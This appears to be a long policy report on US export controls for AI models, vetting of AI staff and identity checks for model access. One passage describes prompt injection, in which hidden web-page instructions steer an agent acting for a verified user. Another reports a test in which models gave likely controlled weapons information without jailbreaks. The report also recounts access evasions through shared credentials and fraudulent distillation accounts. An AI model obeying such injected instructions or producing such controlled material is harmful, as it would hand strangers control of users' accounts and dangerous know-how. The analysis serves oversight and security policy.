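Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have used the exclusion, since it covers widely distributed software. This argument seems weaker than the one for open-weight models, because Anthropic let the public use Fable without distributing the software.

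### Is using a hosted model an export?

An engineer in Toronto who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. For years, BIS held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It said so in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

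If the engineer moves to Chicago, Anthropic has made a deemed export only if it has "released" technology or source code to her. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not alone a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. By that standard, Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a chatbot's reply a release of the chatbot.

The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Access to the service can gradually give the rival something like a copy of the model. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this to its models, and government lawyers could cite those complaints against the company.

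Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. With a lot of effort, an expert can turn object code back into something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. If the chance of slow, imperfect copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a hosted model one. This is a strong argument about what the current rules mean, but a weaker one about what they should be, because distillation may be a far more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program.

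In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

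Commerce has not conceded that hosted access falls outside export control. When Lutnick let approved organisations back onto Mythos 5, he wrote that they no longer needed a licence "to export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the model, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Those organisations were getting hosted access, so even as he relaxed the control, Lutnick repeated the theory that such access can require an export licence.

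### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that removed the entry for weights also restricts remote access, but to chips and not models. It targets a version of the loophole that Egan and Heim described in 2023, in which Chinese firms rent chips they cannot buy. BIS wants to stop companies from getting around its restrictions through "data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

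The rule requires a licence for the movement or new use of a chip, so it applies whether or not remote access counts as an export. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia if it knows that the data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a firm based in China. If the data centre already has the chips and later switches to serving the Chinese firm, that change needs a licence too. The same applies if the customer is a subsidiary in Singapore whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

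The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. BIS's strictest category generally covers chips that score at least 4,800, so the threshold equals 2,500 of the least powerful chips in that category, or fewer of the more powerful ones. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work between buildings. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

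This rule differs from the control on Fable because it depends on where a company has its headquarters. A data centre does not have to check every user's passport, and a Chinese engineer at a French carmaker is unaffected. The rule also applies regardless of what the chips are running. A Chinese company could rent 200 of them to run an open-weight hacking model without reaching the threshold, but would reach it by renting 5,000 to forecast the weather. The rule might slow the training of new Chinese models, but it does not restrict which foreigners may use an existing American model.

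### When the answer itself is controlled

A model can also produce information that would need a licence if a human engineer sent it. The law applies based on what the information is for, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a detailed design for a missile guidance system, which is equally dangerous whether it appears in a leaked document or a chat window.

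The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models already produce export-controlled information. Working with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military technology, it asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows only that models can produce the kind of material the rules control.

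If a user in China gets such an answer, the exporter is most likely the AI company, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. A company can face civil penalties under export law without intending to break it, so it could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

The exclusion for published information would cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. It would not cover a working design that a model creates by combining scattered facts, if nobody has published that design. A private reply to one user is not itself a publication, however many people use the same model.

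Complying with these rules would be extremely difficult. An expert can take hours to work out whether a technical document is controlled, and the answer depends on who receives it. The same paragraph might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A model would have to make this judgement in seconds, without information about the reader's nationality. If it refused every question that might touch on a controlled subject, it couldn't be used for much of the ordinary work in aerospace, chipmaking and advanced manufacturing.

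Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, accept that filters will sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models can give the same answer. This would limit the controls to cases where they might prevent something, but the government would have to give up the idea that every controlled fact needs a licence.

Rozenshtein thinks concern about outputs might also explain the June order. Code for attacking a network could count as information needed to use controlled hacking tools, so the government might ban foreign access altogether if it believed that Fable's filters could not block such code. However, the letter restricted two named models and did not mention any type of answer.

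### China's draft controls

China is also writing export controls for AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but the draft would not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The proposal therefore distinguishes between having a model and using it, as the Diffusion Rule did.

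The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The licensing provision suggests that a company might need some form of permission before it publishes a new restricted model. If so, China would regulate the release itself, which American law does not. That could matter a lot, because Chinese companies produce many of the world's most popular open-weight models. But a simplified licence could be a formality, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

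Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and must keep doing so until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### The lawsuit that ended too soon

The only customer known to have challenged the June order in court was Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is American, but its software team includes Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving US citizens. Legion sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

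Legion's main argument was that the government had exceeded the powers Congress gave it in both the 2018 export control law and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The emergency powers law is the basis for most economic sanctions. It is broader than export law in some ways, and the Treasury has already used it to ban certain cloud services for Russia. But it does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that Fable and its answers are such materials.

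Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on Commerce's legal theory. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, had chosen to negotiate. Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will not know whether it would hold up in court.

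Short-lived controls are hard to challenge because they may end before a court rules, leaving it nothing to decide. In a long dispute over computer files for 3D-printing guns, the State Department argued that the constitutional claims were moot because it no longer regulated exports of the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023).

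### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent for controlling a model is the American attempt to control encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. For much of the 1990s, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could sell it in the United States but generally had to weaken the version they sold abroad, often by limiting keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by using spare computers to try the possibilities. A 128-bit key, the usual strong version, has about 300 septillion times as many possible values.

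Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech. While the case continued, President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, which let people export source code freely in a printed book but not on a disk. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges found that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no meaningful appeal to a court.

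The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Later that year, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

By then the controls had largely failed. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt PGP, a popular American encryption program, by scanning printed books of its source code. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened export-strength keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

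People who oppose export controls on models can cite much of this. The encryption rules also gave foreigners a deliberately weaker product, which left honest users less safe while determined ones found a way round. But a control is more likely to work on frontier models than it was on 1990s encryption. A good programmer could write an encryption program alone, and its source code fitted in a book. Training a frontier model takes an enormous computing cluster, so fewer people can replace what the government withholds, at least for a while. The company can also keep the weights and improve the safeguards on a hosted model at any time, whereas nobody could update every copy of a weak web browser.

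The free speech argument is also harder to make for weights than for source code, which people write and read. Weights come out of an automated training process, and no one can learn what the model's makers think by reading billions of numbers. The Ninth Circuit judges said they were not treating all software as expressive. But researchers share weights to study and build on them, much as they share code, and a ban on publication would stop that exchange. The argument is strongest for a university that wants to publish an open-weight model and weakest for a company that sells hosted access and keeps the file secret. Even if weights are not speech, the answers people receive from a model and the questions they ask it might be.

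It is unclear whether courts would treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The faults that the judges found in Bernstein's case suggest what those protections would need to fix, and the June letter had similar faults. It applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), and gave no specific reasons. The 2018 law also exempts export decisions from the usual rules for challenging government agencies in court. Congress could require a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal without giving up control of dangerous weights, because a company can keep the weights locked away while it waits for a decision.

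## Do background checks work, and what do they cost?

The US government runs background checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens, nuclear weapons and state secrets. Its records show how many people it checks and refuses, what a check costs and how long it takes. Nobody knows how many attacks the checks have prevented, and some people have passed them and then done great harm. Given the expense and delay, checking a few people with deep access, such as AI company staff who can copy a model's weights, is much easier to justify than checking everyone who wants to use a model.

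### Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

People in American laboratories who handle dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause anthrax and Ebola, undergo a security risk assessment, which is an electronic records check by the FBI. The FBI looks for facts that bar someone by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, and repeats the check every three years.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people.

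| Reason for refusal | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| An official ruling of mental illness or incapacity | 1 |

Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. The yearly number of refusals has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015.

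None of these people failed because the FBI found a plan to misuse a pathogen. The law relies on facts that a computer search can find, because a search cannot find intentions. The check can therefore reject a harmless scientist whose visa has lapsed, and it will pass one who plans to kill but has a clean record. Such a simple check is fast. The FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003, but by the end of 2004 it was routinely finishing checks within 45 days.

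The laboratories' record since then looks excellent. In 2024 they reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other case. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the FBI's checks, because the laboratories also have locks and inventories, and the programme inspected them 196 times that year.

### The anthrax letters

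In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. No court has tested the evidence, and some scientists still doubt it.

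If the FBI was right, the government had already vetted the attacker. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records after his death. They concluded that he had been seriously disturbed for many years, and that he would not have qualified for his security clearance if investigators had followed up on those records.

The FBI's risk assessments began partly in response to the anthrax attacks, but they would probably have missed Ivins too. They check for convictions and official rulings, and he had neither. He kept his access to anthrax for several years after the assessments started.

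A stricter rule on mental health might have stopped Ivins, but it could also backfire. Between 2012 and 2018, the Defense Department made about 2.4 million vetting decisions and refused or withdrew access for psychological reasons alone in 12 cases, according to figures in Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. Seeking mental health care was not the only reason in any of them. If seeing a psychiatrist could end a career, people with problems like Ivins's would have a strong reason to avoid treatment, and their employers would be even less likely to find out about those problems.

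### Checking people again after they start work

After people pass a check, they can get into debt, start drinking or come to hate their employer. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program therefore requires people who work with nuclear weapons to keep meeting standards of mental stability, alertness, competence and reliability, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Such a programme can remove a loyal officer who has become too ill or exhausted to do the job safely, as well as a disloyal one.

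Close supervision can also become a formality. In 2014 the Defense Department ordered two reviews after a series of incidents in its nuclear forces. The reviewers found that the reliability programmes were too complex, and that frequent, intrusive inspections had led units to focus on the next inspection instead of on whether their people were reliable. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the armed services then simplified their rules and that the Air Force centralised some of the paperwork.

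Civilian regulators are also reconsidering the burden of screening workers. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would reduce random drug testing for most workers at the plants the commission regulates. An AI company that borrowed its rules from the nuclear industry would need to check which of those rules the industry still finds useful.

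### Security clearances

A security clearance is the closest precedent for a thorough check on AI staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the US government's background investigations, reported completing more than 2.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year (DCSA, 2025). Most were much simpler than a clearance investigation. About 426,400 were for Secret clearances and 142,800 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026).

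The table shows the prices DCSA (2025) set for civilian agencies from October 2026 and the average waits ClearanceJobs reported for defence contractors' staff.

| Clearance | Price of investigation | Total wait | Time spent investigating | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $455 | 197 days | 59 days | 117 days |
| Top Secret | $5,890 | 243 days | 97 days | 126 days |

Starting the case takes the remaining three weeks or so. At both levels, officials take longer to decide than to investigate, so hiring more investigators would only partly solve the problem.

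These wait figures are more reliable than older ones because DCSA now averages all its cases instead of only the fastest 90%. GAO audited the government's earlier timing data and found that 86% of the figures it analysed were wrong.

About 80% of new federal workers can start on a preliminary decision, before their background checks are finished, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Officials make that decision after reviewing the worker's forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. The 80% figure is rough because only about half of the agencies supplied data.

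Letting people start work before their checks are finished is risky. In 2017 the Defense Department refused clearances to 486 contractors who had earlier received an interim decision. It had given 165 of them interim access, and 151 of those had undisclosed problems that the initial checks had missed, according to the official letter that Jones cites. An AI company that let new staff handle weights before it finished checking them would run the same risk, and someone might need only one day of access to steal the weights.

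Once someone has a clearance, software keeps searching official records for new problems. This "continuous vetting" covers about 4.2 million people and costs agencies $6.95 per person per month. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Partly as a result, DCSA's backlog rose from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000, still far below its 2018 peak of 725,000.

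### How often do people fail?

No one publishes a refusal rate for clearance applicants alone. The Defense Department closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and refused or withdrew access in 1,810 of them, or about 0.2%. That total includes simpler checks and reviews of existing staff, so an applicant's chance of failing may be quite different. The department refused or withdrew far more clearances in earlier years, averaging about 5,657 a year from 2016 to 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021).

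Agencies also count refusals differently. In fiscal 2015 the CIA reported refusing 8.5% of applicants and the FBI 0.1%. The FBI may drop unsuitable applicants earlier without recording this as a refusal, so its lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more lenient.

Financial problems are the most common reason for refusal. They were among the reasons for 378 of the 486 contractors refused in 2017, while foreign influence was a reason for only 33. Debt matters because someone who needs money may sell secrets. It is also much easier to find than disloyalty, since banks and courts keep records of it. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, for example, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

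### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Background checks may well deter dangerous people from applying, and supporters can argue that this is why few people fail them. But nobody can count the spies and terrorists who were deterred.

A fall in applications would not show whether checks deter criminals, because checks also put off honest people. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on working for the government because of the vetting. The council, which oversees federal vetting, does not know how many, and it would find it even harder to count the criminals who were put off.

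A long period without attacks is also weak evidence that background checks work if attackers are rare. Suppose one scientist in 10,000 would misuse a pathogen if given access. Even if the FBI's check had never caught anybody, there would be a 41% chance that the 8,902 people with approval included no such scientist.

A proper experiment would give some people access without vetting them and compare their behavior with that of vetted people. No government is likely to approve it, and because attackers are so rare, it might have to run for decades to produce a useful result. The 18 refusals in 2024 do not help either, because there is no way to tell whether any of those people would have been dangerous if given access.

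### Why most of the people a check flags are innocent

When dangerous people are rare, even an accurate check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model's most dangerous functions, 10 of them are dangerous, and the check catches 95% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 or 10 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one in 1,050 of the people flagged would be dangerous.

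A company could refuse everyone it flags. This would stop nearly all the attackers and turn away 1% of legitimate users, which could be justified if one attack might kill thousands of people. But it would be very bad for the 10,000 people refused, especially if other companies or employers learned that they had failed the check.

The company could instead investigate only the people it flagged. At the government's price for a Top Secret investigation, this would cost about $59 million, compared with $5.9 billion for investigating all one million applicants. If the investigation was as accurate as the first check, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, about 9 dangerous people and 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because someone with no criminal record will look harmless both times.

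Checking a smaller group can change these results. The table applies the same check to different groups.

| Group | Dangerous people | Dangerous people caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 applicants | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 people with the same average risk | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 people including one dangerous person | 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
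| 1,000 people including all ten | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

In the smaller group, the check will flag only ten people, few enough for a company to interview each one properly and correct its mistakes. But the smaller size does not by itself make the check more reliable. If the group's members are no more dangerous than average, almost everyone flagged will still be innocent.

The results improve greatly if the smaller group contains a larger share of the dangerous people. A company might achieve this by checking only those who ask for functions that an attacker would want. Investigating all 25 people an organisation may enrol in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier would cost about $147,000 at the Top Secret price, which a power company with a real need could afford.

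The 95% in this calculation is an assumption, and the real figure may be far lower for foreign spies because an intelligence service, unlike a lone attacker, can look for a recruit with a clean record. If the check caught only 20% of such people, eight of the ten would get through, and the company would still flag 10,000 innocent applicants.

### Vetting the staff of AI companies

AI company staff are a much more promising group to check, because only a few of them have access to the model weights. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working for companies in China. Google hired him in 2019, three years before the alleged copying began, so a check at hiring could not have caught it. Companies also need to monitor how staff use their access.

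Firms in aerospace, chipmaking and defence already combine the two in written technology control plans, which set out who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's export office looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that every frontier AI company with foreign staff who might reach controlled information should have such a plan.

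The plans would need some changes for AI companies. A chipmaker keeps its secrets in files and can record who opens each one, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for instance when an employee tests whether it can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends that companies record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These records might expose a thief who had passed every check, and they would work equally well for American and foreign staff.

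The article also proposes matching the depth of vetting to the damage an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check immigration status and search government lists of restricted people |
| Use unreleased models, or run tests of hacking and weapons skills | Also review travel, business interests and contacts in countries of concern |
| Move raw weights or turn off safeguards | Also examine finances and foreign ties as for a security clearance, with continuous vetting |

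Under this scheme, the checks would barely affect most employees. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 50 can move the weights. Investigating those 50 would cost about $295,000 at the price of a Top Secret investigation, and monitoring them would cost about $4,200 a year. If the investigation wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, the company could expect to wrongly flag one person for every two times it investigated all 50.

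A draft standard for Security Level 5, from a group called the SL5 Task Force, similarly combines graduated vetting with monitoring and limits on access. Researchers at RAND defined five levels of protection for AI weights, and the fifth is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Vetting can't be the only barrier against a state that can choose its recruits. If a company requires two people to approve any transfer of weights, for example, a spy also has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

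### What the government has offered

An AI company cannot search intelligence files for links between a job applicant and a foreign spy service. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving AI developers wider access to the government's vetting programmes. They say companies and officials could do this voluntarily, without a new regulator, but warn that voluntary cooperation would improve security only in certain areas and only at participating companies.

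The Trump administration made a similar offer in early June 2026, about a week before it restricted Anthropic's models. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies to secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting."

This help could let companies avoid a legal obstacle in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. When a Californian employer uses an outside firm to investigate someone, state law requires the employer to describe the inquiry to that person in writing, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company does not want to give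 a suspected spy its assessment of them.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's disclosure procedures for a small number of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make it easier to investigate a spy without alerting them, but harder for an innocent researcher to discover that investigators had confused her with someone else. Since most flagged people are likely to be innocent, a company that relied on secret recommendations would need an independent way for staff to appeal.

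Checks would also be slow if the government used its ordinary clearance process. At the average speed, a researcher who began a Top Secret application on 26 June 2026, the day GPT-5.6 came out, would get an answer in late February 2027, after at least two more major models had been released. If she earned $1 million a year and could do no useful work while she waited, the delay would cost the company about $666,000, more than a hundred times the price of the investigation. She could probably do other work, but the delay would still be likely to cost more than the investigation.

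The ordinary clearance process also excludes many of the people in question, because the US government generally gives clearances only to American citizens. Agencies would need to adapt their methods or build a separate process for foreign researchers, whose contacts abroad are the hardest for a company to assess.

### What could be lost by putting off foreign researchers

AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in another country, according to research from Georgetown's CSET that Just Security cites. Among researchers worldwide who published at the leading AI conferences, 38% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, according to a MacroPolo study.

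These figures give only a rough idea of how many staff a nationality rule would affect. Some of the 70% are Americans who studied abroad, and others have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. AI companies do not publish how many of their employees are foreign persons.

A company may need an export licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign employee. It has to apply separately for each person and supply a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee cannot start the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries, but none covers Chinese citizens. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens.

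Few AI staff should currently need a licence just to work with weights, because the Commerce Department removed weights from its control list in November. The main difficulty is the information they might get from a model. Just Security suggests that AI companies keep Chinese citizens out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but let them use the companies' models for other work. Chinese citizens would be barred from some jobs but could still work at these companies.

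If American companies went much further with background checks, they could lose people to their competitors. China already runs recruitment programmes such as Qiming, and it has tried to attract leading researchers who have no previous connection to the country. A researcher whom an American company rejects as a risk may take her knowledge to a laboratory in Beijing, which would help the rival that the checks were meant to hold back.

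### The case for excluding foreign staff

Before June, administration officials discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models at American companies. They dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. There are reasons for the proposal besides suspicion of foreigners.

A government can pressure a loyal and honest person by threatening her family. If a researcher's parents live in China, Chinese security services may be able to reach them at any time. A background check looks for signs of what she has done or might want to do, and there may be none until she is threatened. Reviewing her foreign contacts would reveal that she has parents in China, but this is true of thousands of people who will never steal anything.

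American investigators can also get much less information about someone who grew up in a hostile country. They can't visit an applicant's old neighbours in Shanghai as they could in Ohio, and they can't rely on Chinese police records. The same investigation would therefore catch a smaller share of the dangerous people among these applicants, however many there are. The government limits clearances to citizens, reflecting a judgement that an individual assessment is not enough to protect its most valuable secrets.

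Citizenship is a poor test for spies, though. Suppose 1,000 employees can use a company's unreleased models, 400 of them are foreign, and one of the 1,000 is a spy. Excluding all the foreigners would remove 399 or 400 innocent people. It would stop the spy only if he was foreign, and some spies, like Ames, are American. The company would also lose two-fifths of the people working on its best models.

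Excluding foreign staff is easiest to defend for the few people who can move the weights. If 20 of those 50 employees were foreign, a company could give them other work. Losing even one copy of the weights could be disastrous, and no background check can rule out a threat against someone's family. Exclusion would still miss an American thief, or a naturalised citizen whose parents in Shanghai could be threatened.

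## Can identity and credentials be verified at scale?

A company can check remotely and fairly cheaply that the person opening an account has a genuine identity document and a matching face. It is much harder to know who uses the account afterwards, whether they do the job they claim to do, and what they want the model for. The best-documented evasions of 2026 involved fraudulent accounts, resellers and a contractor's valid login. Published reports of these evasions do not describe anyone having to defeat a document and face check.

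### What each check establishes

Suppose a security researcher in Lisbon applies for access to a model with fewer safeguards. The company has to answer several questions about her, and each answer can be wrong for a different reason.

| Question | Usual evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | Photographs of a passport or identity card | It is forged, or the holder got it by fraud |
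| Does it belong to the applicant? | A live selfie | The image is fake, or the real owner is helping someone else |
| Does she still control the account? | Secure sign-in | She has sold it, or someone has taken it over |
| Is she the one sending requests? | Sign-in records and monitoring | She shares her login, or an AI agent acts for her |
| Who is behind an organisation? | Registration number and address | It is a front for another company |
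| What is her profession? | Certificates, references and past work | They are fake, borrowed or out of date |
| What is her purpose? | Her own description | She lies, or changes her mind |
| What is her nationality? | Passport | She has another one |

AI agents make it harder to tell who is sending a request. A researcher might leave an agent running overnight, and it could send thousands of requests that she never reads. If the agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions, it may follow them, which would let a stranger direct a verified account without stealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the methods of opportunistic hackers.

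Nationality is harder to prove than it looks, because a passport shows only one citizenship. Someone with two passports can choose which to present, and it may not be the one that counts under the deemed-export rule. Many driving licences do not show nationality. A company that accepts either document can confirm a name but may be unable to apply a nationality rule.

### How often do identity checks go wrong?

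*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product that performed about equally well for every group wrongly rejected 10.5% of participants (±4.5 percentage points). Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

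If a company checked 10 million users with a product that wrongly rejected 10.5%, about a million legitimate users would fail on the first attempt. Anthropic says people fix most failures by retaking the photo or using a different document. If nine in ten did so, about 100,000 people would still need manual review. At the same rates, a company with 5,000 users would have about 50 people to review.

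Wrongful rejections are easier to measure than successful frauds, because a forger who passes has no reason to report the fraud. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an error rate for either on its verification pages.

In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical issue in its verification process, for which it apologised. It did not explain the fault, but it wanted these people to repeat the process, so it may have approved some of them without a complete check.

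The correction left some users worse off than the fault had. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that they lost their approval after more than a month and that the second check found them ineligible. Support staff told the user that they could not restore the old result or change the new one. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals.

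Another user passed Persona's document check and was then told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account "is ineligible" (*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*). The message does not distinguish between these two very different problems. OpenAI may have had good reasons to refuse these people, and their posts give only their side. But applicants cannot correct an error without knowing whether the problem is with their passport, device or line of work.

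### How outsiders got into Mythos

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use it. They were still using it two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This account comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting, which the group supported with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

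One member of the forum worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials. The group then guessed the model's online location, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web.

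Checking the contractor's employee more carefully at the start would probably not have helped, since the employee apparently had a real identity and a real job. The problem arose when other people used the employee's access. The contractor's login may also have granted too much access, because knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also inferred from how easily the forum users had got in that China must already have done so.

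Lindner's first point follows from simple arithmetic. If each of n people independently has a chance q of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2.5% for a team of 25, the limit in Anthropic's highest tier, and about 7% for 75 people, the limit in the next tier. But if 200 organisations each had 25 users, 5,000 people would have access and the chance would be 99%. Limiting the size of each team therefore does little to protect the whole programme unless the company also limits the number of teams or makes access harder to share.

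### Thousands of accounts for one customer

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of evading this ban to train their own models on Claude's answers. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The table shows the five for which it gave totals.

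| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 |
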